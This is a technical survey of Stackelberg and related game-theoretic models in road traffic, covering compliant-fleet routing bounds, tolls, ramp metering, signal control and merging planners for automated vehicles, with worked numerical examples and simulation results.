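Bonifaci and colleagues show that, for any network and any travel-time functions, a variant of SCALE produces a total travel time no higher than the optimum for 1 + √(1 − α) times as much traffic. With α = 3/4, the total is no higher than that of a perfectly coordinated network carrying 50% more cars. For networks with one origin and one destination, Swamy shows that a leader who also charges tolls can reach the optimum, and that no driver's toll has to exceed 1/α times the average trip time at the optimum.

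### The smallest share that reaches the optimum

A follower stays on the route the optimum assigns it only if no other route is quicker. The leader must therefore control all the traffic that the optimum puts on slower routes. This is half of the traffic in the two-road example. On the Braess network it is all of the traffic, because the optimum sends everyone along the two original routes, which take 1.5 hours each, while the shortcut would take 1 hour. If the fast road in the two-road example took x¹⁰⁰ hours, the optimum would put only 4.5% of the traffic on the slow road, so the leader would need to control only that much.

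Kaporis and Spirakis showed that the smallest sufficient share can be computed efficiently for networks with one origin and destination, although finding the best strategy for a smaller share is NP-hard. Sharon and colleagues studied the same quantity for a system in which compliant travelers opt in to small tolls that steer their route choice.

A leader may also need a minimum share of the traffic to have any effect. On the narrowed road, selfish drivers put three quarters of the traffic on the fast road and a quarter on the slow one. If a leader with up to a quarter of the traffic sends it all down the slow road, the followers take its place on the fast road. Total travel time falls only if the leader controls more than a quarter, and the leader needs five eighths to reach the optimum. Sharma and Williamson worked out the minimum share needed to reduce total travel time on parallel roads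 with linear travel times. A small fleet that routes its cars for the public good may therefore inconvenience its passengers without helping anyone.

### Automated cars among human drivers

Many recent models treat automated cars as the compliant share. *Stackelberg Routing of Autonomous Cars in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks* (Kolarich and Mehr, 2022) also accounts for automated cars driving closer together, so that each one slows a road by less than a human-driven car does. Let μ be the smallest ratio of these two effects on any road, so that μ = 1/2 means an automated car on that road adds half as much delay as a human-driven one.

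If everyone chooses selfishly, the known limit on the ratio is 4μ/(4μ − 1), which is 4/3 when μ is 1 and 2 when μ is 1/2. There is no limit when μ is 1/4 or less. Kolarich and Mehr prove that SCALE lowers the limit. When μ is 1/2, it falls from 2 to 1.76 if a quarter of the traffic is automated and to 1.52 if half is. Shorter gaps also improve the optimum against which the ratio is measured, so a high ratio does not mean that automated cars have made trips longer. Mehr and Horowitz had shown earlier, though, that the extra capacity can worsen congestion when both kinds of car choose their routes selfishly. Kolarich and Mehr do not know how close their limits are to the true worst case, so their proof shows that SCALE improves the guarantee but not that it improves every network.

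*When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) uses the same structure for lane choice at a bottleneck. Automated cars with information about the whole system commit to lanes that minimize total delay, and human drivers respond to the traffic they see around them.

Making all drivers care somewhat about others can work better than making only some of them care. Bonifaci and colleagues cite a result of Chen and Kempe, in which each driver puts weight β on the average travel time of all drivers and the rest on their own. If every driver has the same positive β, the total travel time is at most 1/β times the optimum on any network, under a mild condition on the travel times. But if any fixed share of drivers is completely selfish, the bridge construction applies and the ratio of total travel time to the optimum has no upper limit, however much weight the other drivers put on the average.

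### Drivers who ignore the advice

The theorems treat the compliant share as fixed, but drivers may stop complying, because the leader's routes are often slower than the ones they would choose. *Market share maximizing strategies of CAV fleet operators may cause chaos* (2025) gives an example with two roads, whose travel times are 1 + 2x and 2 + x when a share x of the traffic uses them. At the Wardrop equilibrium both roads take 2.33. At the optimum each road carries half the traffic, the first takes 2 and the second 2.5, and the average is 2.25. Suppose an operator controls every car and rotates its customers between the roads so that each averages 2.25. A customer who left the service could always drive the faster road and take 2. Customers therefore stay only if a minute as a passenger bothers them less than 8/9 as much as a minute of driving, and the paper calls it unrealistic to expect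 this of everyone.

Competition between planners can help. *When Competition Helps* (Geffner, Karpas and Tennenholtz, 2025) returns to the original two roads and assumes that every car is automated, that planners route the cars daily, and that passengers can override the advice. If a planner rotates its cars between the roads, each averages 0.75 hours, but a car that always takes the fast road needs only 0.5, so something has to deter passengers from defecting. A single planner could do this only by worsening traffic for all its own customers. Several planners can respond to a defection by routing more selfishly for a few days, which slows the fast road without hurting all of them at once.

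Whether this works depends on the share of traffic the planners would put on the fast road if they competed for just one day. If the share is more than 3/4, there are strategies that settle at the optimum, never punish all the planners together, and give no planner or passenger anything to gain by abandoning them. If it is less than 3/4, no strategies meet all three conditions. N equal planners would put N/(N + 1) of the traffic on the fast road, so four planners are enough and two are not. The result requires that planners and passengers care enough about future days and that planners can detect defections.

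Geffner and colleagues also reverse the usual order of play when they consider human drivers, who move first and take the quickest routes before the planners respond. The planners then gain nothing from commitment, because the model assumes that the drivers' routes do not change.

*Fragmented Obedient Equilibria in Routing Games* (Wang and Anastasopoulos, 2026) studies competing route recommenders, each of which minimizes its own users' average travel time. Every recommender picks its mix of routes at random, and no user may expect to gain more than a tolerance ε by ignoring the recommendation. On the Braess network, a larger ε can lower travel times because the recommenders can then give some users worse routes, but total travel time can still stay above the optimum and above what a single recommender serving everyone could achieve.

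In Brown, Nadendla and Das (2024), *TASR*, travelers follow advice with a probability that reflects their trust in the platform. The platform knows these probabilities and gives quicker routes to skeptical travelers, who may reject a slow one, and slower routes to fully trusting travelers. In simulations with a single origin and destination on the Sioux Falls network, a sixth of the travelers always followed the advice, a sixth never did, and the rest had trust levels in between. The average trip took 19.29 minutes, compared with 19.32 under SCALE and 19.00 under perfect obedience. On the much larger Sydney network, total travel time was about 10% lower with the new method than with largest latency first, but this gap was smaller than the typical variation between runs. The older strategies were also at a disadvantage, because Brown and colleagues made them treat any group with trust of at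 least 0.5 as fully obedient and everyone else as disobedient.

Brown and colleagues also object that selfish drivers cannot see which routes the compliant cars take, or coordinate with one another. This is less serious for commuters than for a car in a merge, because commuters only need to know how long each road takes, which they can learn from a navigation app or a few weeks of experience. It is more serious for one-time events such as a crash or a concert, when drivers have no chance to settle into an equilibrium.

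### Leaders with their own interests

All of these guarantees assume a leader that wants to minimize everyone's travel time, but a company may care only about its own cars. *The Price of Selfish Stackelberg Leadership in a Network Game* (Goldberg and Polpinit, 2007) compares the outcome when such a company chooses first with the outcome when two companies choose at the same time. Suppose one company has 3/5 of the traffic and the other has 2/5, and there are two roads. One takes x hours when a fraction x of the traffic uses it, and the other always takes 1.2 hours.

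| | First company on the fast road | Second company on the fast road | First company's total time | Second company's total time | Combined total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| First company leads | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| System optimum | – | – | – | – | 0.84 |

The leader puts all its cars on the fast road because it knows the other company will move some of its cars away. This cuts the leader's travel time by 0.02 and raises its rival's by 0.07, so total travel time rises by about 5.7%. The leading firm in von Stackelberg's duopoly has the same advantage, but here road users as a whole are worse off.

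Goldberg and Polpinit prove that with two companies and linear travel times on parallel roads, a selfish leader can raise total travel time by at most 32.2% over simultaneous choice. The example above is the worst case for two roads, and the worst-case increase for more roads is between 5.7% and 32.2%. If each road's travel time is proportional to its traffic, a selfish leader does not raise the total. The bridge construction also applies here on general networks. Bonifaci and colleagues note that even the leader's own travel time can be arbitrarily large compared with the optimal total for everyone.

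*Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games* considers two routes and a fleet that aims to maximize human drivers' travel time. If the fleet announced a single route, the other drivers would avoid it, as in matching pennies. The fleet's best commitment is to pick a route at random and send all its cars there, which makes travel times on both routes swing widely from day to day. In the paper's example, no equilibrium exists if the fleet and the drivers choose at the same time and the drivers do not randomize.

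### Worst cases, steady flows and queues

A price-of-anarchy bound covers the worst network and the worst traffic, so results on ordinary roads may be far below it. In the Sioux Falls simulations of Brown and colleagues, total latency under largest latency first was less than 2% above the result with perfect obedience when all trips had the same origin and destination. With several origins and destinations, it was 14% or 21% above, depending on the amount of traffic.

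Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, add that worst-case equilibria are unusually fragile. In games with a finite number of drivers, every driver in such an equilibrium is indifferent between their current route and the one they would take at the optimum. The two-road example has the same property, since both roads take an hour at the selfish outcome. A small incentive would still not bring about the optimum there, because the fast road speeds up as drivers leave it, which gives them a reason to return. A fee worth a hundredth of an hour on the fast road would shift only a hundredth of the traffic.

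The models also assume steady flows. Travel time on each road depends only on its level of traffic, the number of cars never changes, and nobody leaves earlier or later to avoid congestion. Other models track vehicles over time and let them queue. According to *On the Price of Anarchy in Packet Routing Games with FIFO* (2025), Koch and Skutella showed that an equilibrium with simple queues can be described as a sequence of steady flows of a particular type. But the proofs for a single steady flow do not cover how a queue builds up or clears.

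Suppose 6,000 cars an hour can take either a freeway or a longer road. The freeway takes 20 minutes without a queue and can carry 4,000 cars an hour, while the longer road takes 30 minutes and has plenty of room. Selfish drivers join the freeway until its queue adds 10 minutes, so every trip takes 30 minutes. *Selfish routing on transportation networks with supply and demand constraints* (2024) proves that, in its model, the optimal routing fills the quickest routes first and keeps them free of queues. In this example, it sends 4,000 cars an hour along the freeway and 2,000 along the longer road, for an average trip of 23.3 minutes.

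A leader with less than a third of the traffic saves no time, because the followers alone still send more than 4,000 cars an hour to the freeway and the queue stays. With exactly a third, arrivals match capacity, so the queue stays at 667 cars. The freeway then carries 4,000 cars an hour and takes 30 minutes, although the same flow without a queue takes 20, so travel time can't be a function of flow alone. A leader with 40% can clear the queue by sending all its cars the long way for about 100 minutes, and can then return some of them to the freeway. If the queue also cuts the freeway's output by 5%, as jams often do, the queue shrinks only when the leader controls more than about 37%.

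## Simulations of ramp metering, tolls and signals

A road authority cannot assign routes to private drivers, but it can make a route less attractive by adding delay or charging a toll. The two-road network shows how much the choice between delay and a toll matters. The fast road takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it, and the slow road always takes one hour.

Suppose a signal delays every car on the fast road by d hours. Drivers use that road until x + d = 1, so a fraction 1 − d of them take it. Every trip still takes an hour because the delay at the signal cancels the time saved by lighter traffic, and the total travel time is 1 for any d between 0 and 1. A toll that drivers consider as bad as half an hour of delay also moves half of them to the slow road, but without adding any delay. This reduces the total travel time to 0.75, the system optimum, and the authority can refund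 the toll revenue.

### What a ramp meter can gain

A ramp meter delays drivers, so it is worthwhile only if it produces a benefit elsewhere. In the earlier example, 6,000 cars an hour set out, and the 20-minute freeway has a bottleneck that passes only 4,000 an hour. Suppose now that half the cars are already on the freeway and have no other route. The other half come from a town and can either enter by a ramp or take a 30-minute town road with plenty of room.

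Without a meter, the freeway queue again grows until every trip takes 30 minutes. A meter that admits 1,000 cars an hour keeps the freeway clear, and the queue forms on the ramp instead, growing until it adds 10 minutes. Only the town drivers, who can avoid this queue by rerouting, wait in it, so their trips still take 30 minutes while through trips take 20. Once the queues have settled, the meter saves 500 hours of travel time per hour of the peak.

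Metering also helps preserve capacity. If a jam cuts the bottleneck's output by 5%, another 200 town drivers an hour have to take the town road. This adds no delay while the town road has room. If those 200 cars slow it by a minute, the freeway queue also grows by a minute and all 6,000 drivers lose a minute, or 100 hours in total for every hour of the peak. Where nobody can reroute, as in the calculation by Papageorgiou and colleagues, moving the queue to the ramp saves no time in itself. Metering then saves time only by preventing the loss of capacity and keeping exits clear.

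Ramps are short, which limits both benefits. A 10-minute wait at 1,000 cars an hour means a queue of 167 cars, more than a kilometer in single file. If the ramp holds only 50 cars, the wait there cannot exceed 3 minutes, and the meter has to admit more cars to keep the queue out of the town's streets. The ramp drivers then wait the other 7 minutes in a freeway queue, and the through drivers save 3 minutes instead of 10.

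### The bilevel metering problem

In the full problem, the authority chooses $r_i(t)$, the number of cars that the meter on ramp i admits in time step t. Let $n_c(t)$ be the number of cars on road section c, $q_i(t)$ the queue on ramp i, and Δ the length of a step. The authority minimizes the total time that everyone spends on the roads and in ramp queues:

$$\min_r\ \Delta\sum_t\Big[\sum_c n_c(t)+\sum_i q_i(t)\Big]$$

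subject to

$$q_i(t+1)=q_i(t)+a_i(t,h)-r_i(t),\qquad 0\le q_i(t)\le Q_i,\qquad r_i^{\min}\le r_i(t)\le r_i^{\max},$$

$$n(t+1)=\Phi(n(t),r(t),h).$$

Here $Q_i$ is the longest queue the ramp can hold, and $a_i$ is the number of cars that arrive at it. Φ is a traffic-flow model, which moves cars from section to section and can include the loss of capacity in a jam. The arrivals depend on h, the number of cars on each route at each departure time, and the drivers choose h. Their half of the problem is a Wardrop equilibrium for each departure time:

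$$h_p>0\ \Rightarrow\ T_p(h,r)=\min_{p'}T_{p'}(h,r),$$

where $T_p$ is the travel time on route p and p′ runs over all routes between the same two places.

Taale and van Zuylen (2003) pose the same problem for traffic signals, with green times in place of metering rates. Because the authority's cost can have many local minima, they use a genetic algorithm. It starts from a random set of timing plans, simulates each one, and repeatedly combines and alters the best, which takes a lot of computing. Taale (2008), in *Integrated Anticipatory Control of Road Networks*, uses a related method on a network with two metered ramps and one signal. A laptop took five minutes to test the 2,340 plans needed for an hour and a half of traffic, compared with four seconds for a rule that only reacts to current traffic.

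### Signals that anticipate drivers

Chen and Ben-Akiva (1998) compare three versions of the signal problem in *Game-Theoretic Formulations of Interaction Between Dynamic Traffic Control and Dynamic Traffic Assignment*. In the Cournot version, the authority and the drivers choose at the same time. In the Stackelberg version, the authority sets the signals first, anticipating the drivers' routes. In the monopoly version, the authority chooses both the signals and the routes.

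Adding a cross street to the two-road network makes the three versions differ. Suppose the signal on the fast road also serves a cross street with a fifth as much traffic, and cars there wait 1 − d hours when cars on the fast road wait d hours. The total now includes the cross traffic.

| | Delay on fast road | Drivers on fast road | Total travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous choice, first stable equilibrium | 0 | All | 1.20 |
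| Simultaneous choice, second stable equilibrium | 1 | None | 1.00 |
| Authority leads | 1 | None | 1.00 |
| Authority also chooses routes | 0 | Half | 0.95 |

In the first equilibrium, the authority gives the fast road all the green because that road is full, which keeps it full. An authority that leads gives the green to the cross street instead. The drivers move to the slow road, where their trips still take an hour, and the cross traffic stops waiting. The authority then has no reason to change the signal back, so it does not need the ability to commit. A toll worth half an hour, with all the green on the fast road, would reduce the total to 0.95.

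Taale simulated a more realistic network of this kind. Drivers can go through an intersection with a signal or take a longer bypass with a higher speed limit. They arrive at a rate of 3,000 an hour during the busiest 15 minutes. Webster's method, a standard formula from the 1950s, sets green times according to the current traffic on each approach.

| Signal control | Green for these drivers, for the cross street (seconds) | Drivers choosing the intersection (per hour) | Minutes via intersection | Minutes via bypass |
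|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed times | 40, 35 | 1,161 | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| Webster's method | 31, 40 | 970 | 7.1 | 6.3 |
| Anticipating routes | 8, 40 | 311 | 8.6 | 6.4 |

The anticipating signal made the intersection slow enough that most drivers took the bypass. Total delay was 20–42% lower than with the other methods, although the cars drove 5–10% farther. The simulation had only one signal, so coordination between signals cannot explain the lower delay.

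The gain depends on the network. When the bypass also crossed the conflicting traffic, the gain was 4–11%. On a symmetric network with two equal routes for each stream, anticipation beat Webster's method by 9% but did no better than signals that a genetic algorithm had optimized for current traffic. The earlier simulations that Taale reviews also gave conflicting results. Wong and colleagues found in 1999 that anticipating routes cut total travel time by 4%, while repeatedly retiming the signals and letting traffic readjust raised it by 7%. Lee and Machemehl ran 3,520 simulations the same year, and the retiming method did best on most of the realistic networks. Chen (1998), in *Integration of dynamic traffic control and assignment*, tested six policies and, by Taale's account, favored the leader-follower one for practical use.

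It is also uncertain how often real signals could get stuck at an equilibrium like the first one in the example. Taale and van Zuylen found several equilibria in an earlier analysis of a small network. Taale looked for them again in a more detailed model, starting with all the traffic on one of two equal routes and moving a tenth of it to the other route in each new run. Every run ended at the same equilibrium, and Taale attributed the earlier result to the formula for travel times. A contribution to the *Book of Abstracts DTA 2023* (2023), from a conference on dynamic traffic assignment, still treats the question as open. Adaptive signals and route choice may not settle at all, and if there are several stable equilibria, engineers need to know which one will occur.

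### Leadership or coordination

Taale's next two networks each have a freeway with a bottleneck, two metered ramps, and one or two signals in the town. Each meter's local rule admits as many cars as the freeway has room for, based on the traffic arriving from upstream. Compared with fixed timings, local rules cut total delay by 1–4%, while control that anticipates drivers' route choices cut it by 42% on one network and 25% on the other. On the network with the 42% cut, the best plan metered the ramps less strictly and held traffic back at the town's signal instead.

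Those figures overstate the benefit of anticipation alone, because the anticipating controller also coordinates the meters with the signals, which the local rules do not. The local metering rule is also a weak baseline, because it does not measure whether the merge is jammed. Taale's comparison does not include a feedback rule that measures crowding just past the ramp, which would correct its own errors.

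Taale's two networks with separate authorities are more informative. A freeway authority runs the ramp meters, a city runs the signals, and each tries to minimize delay on its own roads. The table gives total delay in vehicle-hours.

| Who anticipates | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: both authorities react to current traffic | 142 | 702 |
| Freeway authority leads | 145 | 529 |
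| City leads | 137 | 648 |
| Both anticipate drivers, separately | 137 | 642 |
| Both anticipate drivers, with a joint plan | 139 | 461 |
| System optimum | 130 | 449 |

On the second network, separate anticipation cuts delay by 8% and a joint plan cuts it by 34%, so most of the gain comes from the authorities working together. On the first network, a leading freeway authority cuts delay on its own roads by 8% but raises the city's by 23%, and total delay rises. The selfish leader in Goldberg and Polpinit's work causes the same problem.

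The joint plan on the first network did slightly worse than the separate ones. This should be impossible with perfect optimization, since a joint planner could choose the separate plans. Either the search missed the best plan or its forecast of drivers' routes was inaccurate, so differences of a few percent in these tables are too small to rank the methods.

Some models make one control device the leader and another the follower. *A Stackelberg Game Theoretic Model of Lane-Merging* cites a 2003 paper by Li and Chen that treats ramp metering as a Stackelberg game. In a later model by Li (2009), variable speed limits on the freeway lead and the ramp meters follow. Li reports that this was effective in simulations of a simple network. But if one authority controls both and wants to minimize total travel time, optimizing them together can't do worse than the game, because the authority can choose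 any combination of limits and metering rates that the game could produce.

*Model predictive control for optimal coordination of ramp metering and variable speed* (2001) coordinates ramp metering and speed limits directly, with no leader or follower. Lower speed limits widen the range of traffic densities in which metering is useful. In the simulations, coordinated control reduced congestion and total travel time and increased outflow.

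*A Differential Game Modeling Approach to Dynamic Traffic Assignment and Signal Control* (Li and Shi, 2003) makes a traffic manager the leader and the signals at each intersection the followers. The manager assigns routes to minimize total travel time, and each intersection then sets its green times to minimize its own queues. The model assumes that most travelers follow the manager's advice, so it does not test whether drivers would respond as an authority expects.

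*Collaborative Ramp Metering Control* (Pisarski, 2014) divides the calculation among the ramp meters by treating them as players in a Nash game. Each meter's controller uses measurements from its own stretch of freeway and messages from its neighbors, so no central computer has to solve the whole problem, and one failure does not stop the system. The goal is to spread cars evenly along the freeway, which should reduce braking and accelerating, while keeping travel times low.

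Pisarski solves the game by splitting it into two-player games, some with a leader and some without. The game uses the cell-transmission model of traffic, which divides the road into short sections. In free-flowing traffic, a disturbance affects only the sections downstream, while a jam spreads upstream, so traffic conditions determine which controller affects which. Pisarski tested the method first in this model and then in Aimsun, which simulates individual cars, with traffic data from the south ring road of Grenoble, France. The drivers are not players in the game, so these tests concern how well meters can work together without a leader. *An Efficient Optimization Approach to Real-Time Coordinated and Integrated Freeway Traffic Control* likewise uses a game among controllers because the joint problem for meters and speed limits is too large to solve in real time.

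Automated cars could do some of what a ramp meter does. *Merging control strategies of connected and autonomous vehicles at freeway on-ramps* (Zhu, Easa and Gao, 2022) reviews 44 studies of merging, of which only two set the flow from the ramp. Most plan the paths of individual cars or the order in which they merge, and more than half assume that every car is connected or automated. Strategies for connected cars with human drivers usually assume that the drivers follow advice exactly. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* instead lets human drivers choose for themselves. It models a ramp where entering and exiting cars cross paths, and the automated cars lead by choosing lanes.

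### Slow drivers and wrong models

Anticipation can backfire while drivers are still adjusting. In the cross-street example, suppose the authority gives the cross street all the green, but only a fraction s of the drivers have moved to the slow road. The total travel time is

$$(1-s)(2-s)+s = 1+(1-s)^2.$$

Travel time with the new signal timing is 2 on the first day, when everyone is still on the fast road, compared with 1.2 with the old timing. The new timing is better only after about 55% of the drivers have left the fast road. If a tenth of those remaining switch each day, reaching that point takes eight days, and the authority needs 27 days to make up for the time lost at the start.

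An authority that plans only one day ahead would never make this change, because the next day's total would be 1.81. However, Taale found that planning one day ahead gave results comparable to planning for the final equilibrium on the networks tested. This similarity probably depends on how quickly the simulated drivers switch routes.

A toll is safer while drivers are changing roads. In the original two-road network, total travel time is x² + 1 − x, which falls from 1 to 0.75 as drivers leave the fast road and never exceeds 1. If the toll is 20% too high or too low, total travel time settles at 0.76.

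The gain from anticipation also depends on how well drivers know travel times. Taale's drivers usually pick the quicker route, but not always. In the simulation with the bypass, a tenth of them still went through the intersection when that route took 2.2 minutes longer. When Taale assumed that everyone knew the exact travel times, the gain dropped from 20–42% to 4–15%. Taale attributes this to more drivers changing route when they are uncertain. Alternatively, poorly informed drivers may leave more avoidable delay for an anticipating signal to remove. The gain remained when traffic increased or decreased by 20%, though it was somewhat smaller with more traffic.

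In most of Taale's simulations, the authority plans with the same traffic model that determines the results, so its forecasts are better than any real authority's could be. Taale and van Zuylen ran a stricter test, planning with a simple formula-based model and working out drivers' routes in a separate simulation of individual cars. Taale reports that the results were consistent with those from using a single model, but suggests further tests with other networks and several authorities. Even in the stricter test, the simulated drivers follow the same kind of route-choice formula that the authority uses to predict them. Real commuters might be slower to change. They might also leave home earlier, which none of Taale's simulations allows.

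### Tolls that depend on the driver's choice

In an ordinary Stackelberg game the leader announces an action. In a reverse Stackelberg game, it announces a function that gives its action for every choice the follower might make. Groot (2013), in *Reverse Stackelberg Games*, writes this leader function as

$$\gamma_L:\Omega_F\to\Omega_L,$$

where $\Omega_F$ and $\Omega_L$ are the sets of choices open to the follower and the leader. The follower picks $u_F$, and the leader's action is then $\gamma_L(u_F)$. An ordinary Stackelberg game is the special case in which the function is constant.

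Suppose a trucking company gains $20 by using a road at 8 a.m. instead of 6 a.m., and the authority wants the truck there at 6. A toll that is the same at both hours cannot change the company's choice. A function that charges nothing at 6 and $21 at 8 does, and the authority never has to collect the $21. In general, to bring about a choice $u_F^*$ with the leader's action $u_L^*$, the function must satisfy

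$$\gamma_L(u_F^*)=u_L^*,\qquad J_F(\gamma_L(u_F),u_F)>J_F(u_L^*,u_F^*)\ \text{ for every other } u_F,$$

where $J_F$ is the follower's cost. This resembles the front car's threat to fall back if the rear car did not make room. A toll is more believable, since charging a driver costs the authority almost nothing and the billing system does it automatically.

Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn (2012), in *Dynamic optimal routing based on a reverse Stackelberg game approach*, apply the idea to a freeway network. The authority wants to maximize the flow of traffic, and the drivers want a good combination of time and money:

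1. For each destination, the authority sets a payment or a charge for every possible travel time.
2. Computers in the cars show drivers this list.
3. Each driver chooses a travel time and accepts the money that goes with it.
4. The authority gives the driver a route with that travel time, and the driver follows it.

Suppose drivers on the two-road network value their time at $5 to $15 an hour, spread evenly. The authority charges $2.50 for a half-hour trip and pays $2.50 for a one-hour trip. The quicker trip costs $5 more and saves half an hour, so drivers who value their time at more than $10 an hour choose it. They are half of the total, the trips take as long as promised, and the charges cover the payments. Everyone is better off than when all trips took an hour. Drivers who take the one-hour trip spend the same time as before and receive $2.50, and those who take the half-hour trip pay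 $2.50 to save at least $5 worth of time.

Groot and colleagues argue that such a scheme can outperform the usual practice of telling drivers each route's travel time, which does not generally lead to the system optimum. In the example, information alone would leave everyone on the fast road. But an ordinary charge on the fast road and a payment on the slow one would achieve the same result as the scheme. The reverse game has an advantage over these when the authority wants to price a feature of the trip, such as its duration or starting time, on routes it has not fixed in advance.

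Groot assumes that the leader and follower have complete information, which is a strong assumption for a toll. If drivers in the example valued their time at $7 to $17 an hour, 70% would choose the half-hour trip, and the fast road would take 42 minutes instead of the promised 30. Total travel time would be 0.79, still well below 1, but the authority would have to raise the charge before drivers stopped believing the list.

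## Simulations of merging, lane changing and intersections

A merging car deals with only one or two other drivers, but it has to choose within seconds. The software that picks an automated car's path, known as a planner, can treat the encounter as a Stackelberg game in four steps:

1. List the trajectories open to each car. A trajectory is a path plus a speed at every point along it.
2. Score every combination of trajectories for each car, usually by adding up terms for safety, progress and comfort.
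3. Decide which car leads.
4. Solve the game, and replan from the new positions under receding-horizon control.

The planner also has to predict how the other driver will respond. In a simulation, a second program controls that driver, so the results depend heavily on how closely the planner's predictions match that program's behavior.

### Payoffs in meters

In *A Stackelberg Game Theoretic Model of Lane-Merging*, payoffs are distances. A driver gains a meter for every meter of clear road ahead, up to a limit, and loses a penalty for risk:

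$$\text{merging: } D + wT - g, \qquad \text{staying on the ramp: } D + vT - e.$$

Here g is the distance to the car behind in the main lane, and w is how fast that car is closing in. The merging car's speed is v, and e is its distance to the end of the ramp lane. D is the length of road a lane change needs, and T is how many seconds ahead the driver looks. Aggressive drivers have a shorter T.

Suppose the merging car drives at 20 meters per second, the car behind is 20 meters back and closing at 5 meters per second, D is 10 meters and T is 2 seconds. The penalty for merging is 10 + 10 − 20 = 0, and the penalty for staying is 50 − e. If the road ahead is equally clear in both lanes and the other car keeps its lane and speed, the driver merges once less than 50 meters of ramp remain. If the car behind is 10 meters back, the driver waits until less than 40 meters remain.

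The main-lane driver may also change lanes, however, so the merging driver, who leads, has to predict whether the main-lane driver will go straight or open a gap by moving left. If the main-lane driver is indifferent between the two, the weak Stackelberg rule assumes the choice that is worse for the merging driver.

If merging immediately is not worthwhile, the planner solves a second game with predicted positions to check whether the car could merge after speeding up or slowing down. Either change can bring in a different opponent. For example, a car that slows down has to fit in ahead of the next driver back.

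In the first tests, a car on the ramp at 70 km/h met main-lane traffic at 80 km/h. Aggressive and normal drivers merged ahead of the nearest main-lane car, while a cautious driver slowed down and merged behind two cars. The main-lane cars held preset speeds in these runs, so they did not act as Stackelberg followers.

In further simulations, the main-lane car had its own game model. A cautious main-lane driver slowed down considerably when the merging driver was either timid or pushy, and least when the merging driver was in between. Aggressive main-lane drivers slowed down less than cautious ones but changed lanes more.

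Yoo and Langari (2020), in *A Game-Theoretic Model of Human Driving and Application to Discretionary Lane-Changes*, treat a driver who changes lanes by choice as the leader of a three-car game. The nearest cars behind in the two neighboring lanes respond in turn, and the first anticipates the second's response. Each car can go left, straight or right, which makes 27 combinations.

The simulations paired two of these drivers, with one car starting 50 meters behind the other and traveling 30 km/h faster. Two aggressive drivers changed lanes sooner than two normal ones and came closer to a collision. When both were cautious, neither changed lanes.

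Yoo and Langari warn that the followers' best responses "are not guaranteed" because drivers in this model do not share their payoffs. The payoff formulas show how a prediction of a follower's response can fail. If the leader cuts in 15 meters ahead of a follower, staying in the lane is worth 15 to that follower. The lane to the left has 25 meters of clear road, with another car 10 meters back and closing at 5 meters per second. For a follower who looks T seconds ahead, moving left is worth 25 + 10 − 5T − 10 = 25 − 5T. A follower who looks 1.5 seconds ahead therefore moves left, but one who looks 3 seconds ahead stays and has to brake.

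The leader cannot observe T, so a leader that assumes 1.5 seconds will be wrong about every more cautious driver. The follower may also be solving a different game, with itself as the leader. The equilibrium that the planner computes is therefore one driver's forecast, and the two drivers may not reach it.

### Estimating who leads

The Leader-Follower Game Controller in *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2021) observes each driver in the main lane to infer whether they intend to go first or yield, rather than assuming fixed roles.

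The merging car chooses among 162 trajectories, which differ in whether and when it starts the lane change and whether and when it gives up and returns. Each main-lane car stays in its lane and chooses among 81 speed plans. The payoff is a weighted sum of two safety terms (avoiding collisions and staying on the road), two progress terms, and one term for keeping a comfortable distance.

Drivers who intend to yield are followers. They choose as cautiously as in the 2019 model of uncontrolled intersections by Li, Yao and colleagues, taking the trajectory whose worst case is least bad:

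$$\max_{\gamma_F}\ \min_{\gamma_L}\ R_F(\gamma_L,\gamma_F),$$

where $\gamma_L$ and $\gamma_F$ are the two trajectories and $R_F$ is the follower's total payoff over the planning period. Drivers who intend to go first are leaders, who expect this caution. Because solving these problems over and over is slow, Liu and colleagues trained a neural network in advance to reproduce the answers.

The controller begins with a 50% chance that each main-lane driver is a leader. At every step it compares what the car did with what a leader and a follower would have done, and updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule:

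$$P_t(\text{leader})=\frac{\Lambda_{\text{leader}}\,P_{t-1}(\text{leader})}{\Lambda_{\text{leader}}\,P_{t-1}(\text{leader})+\Lambda_{\text{follower}}\,P_{t-1}(\text{follower})}.$$

Each Λ measures how well its role explains the latest observation. Suppose a leader would be driving at 21 meters per second and a follower at 19, with a typical error of 1. If the car is driving at 19.5, that speed is about 2.7 times as likely for a follower as for a leader, and the probability that the driver is a follower rises from 50% to 73%. Two more observations like this raise it to 88% and then 95%.

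A chance constraint then rules out trajectories whose probability of an unsafe outcome exceeds a limit, which Liu and colleagues set at 10%. If merging ahead of a car is safe only when its driver yields, the controller in this example has to wait for the third observation. The limit applies to all the nearby cars combined, so three cars that each carry a 4% risk would exceed it.

The controller picks the remaining trajectory with the highest expected payoff, follows it for one step and repeats the calculation. It models the interaction with each main-lane car as a separate two-car game, because a joint game would take too long to solve.

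The 10% limit covers only uncertainty about roles. Once the controller has assumed a role for a driver, it treats the predicted trajectory as certain. The real risk can be higher if a driver behaves like neither the model's leader nor its follower.

### A follower who does not watch the leader

Liu and colleagues write that their model takes some inspiration from Stackelberg games but relaxes assumptions that generally fail in traffic. The follower chooses a cautious trajectory without seeing the leader's, and the leader compares its own options with that trajectory held fixed, as in the Nash condition. The solution is not strictly a Stackelberg equilibrium, because the follower's choice is not a best response to the leader's.

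A cautious follower can change the outcome. Take the merging table from the first example, but suppose the gap is so tight that merging ahead of a yielding car is worth only 0.5 to the merging driver, who leads, instead of 3. A true Stackelberg leader waits, because the lane driver then holds speed and the merging driver gets 1. A cautious lane driver, however, yields whatever the leader does, because holding speed could end in a crash. The leader then expects 0.5 from merging and 0 from waiting, so it merges. The merging driver gets 0.5 and the lane driver gets 1, whereas they would have got 1 and 3 if the merging driver had waited and the lane driver had held speed.

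The leader regains some influence over time because the controller predicts the other cars' choices again at each later step of its plan, starting from the positions the plan would produce. Different plans for the merging car therefore lead to different predictions for the others.

The roles also do not determine which car goes first. A merging car can enter ahead of a "leader" if it is far enough in front, or if it is near the end of its lane, where the penalty for running off the road makes it likely to merge even into an uncomfortable gap. The model predicts that the main-lane driver will anticipate this and slow down.

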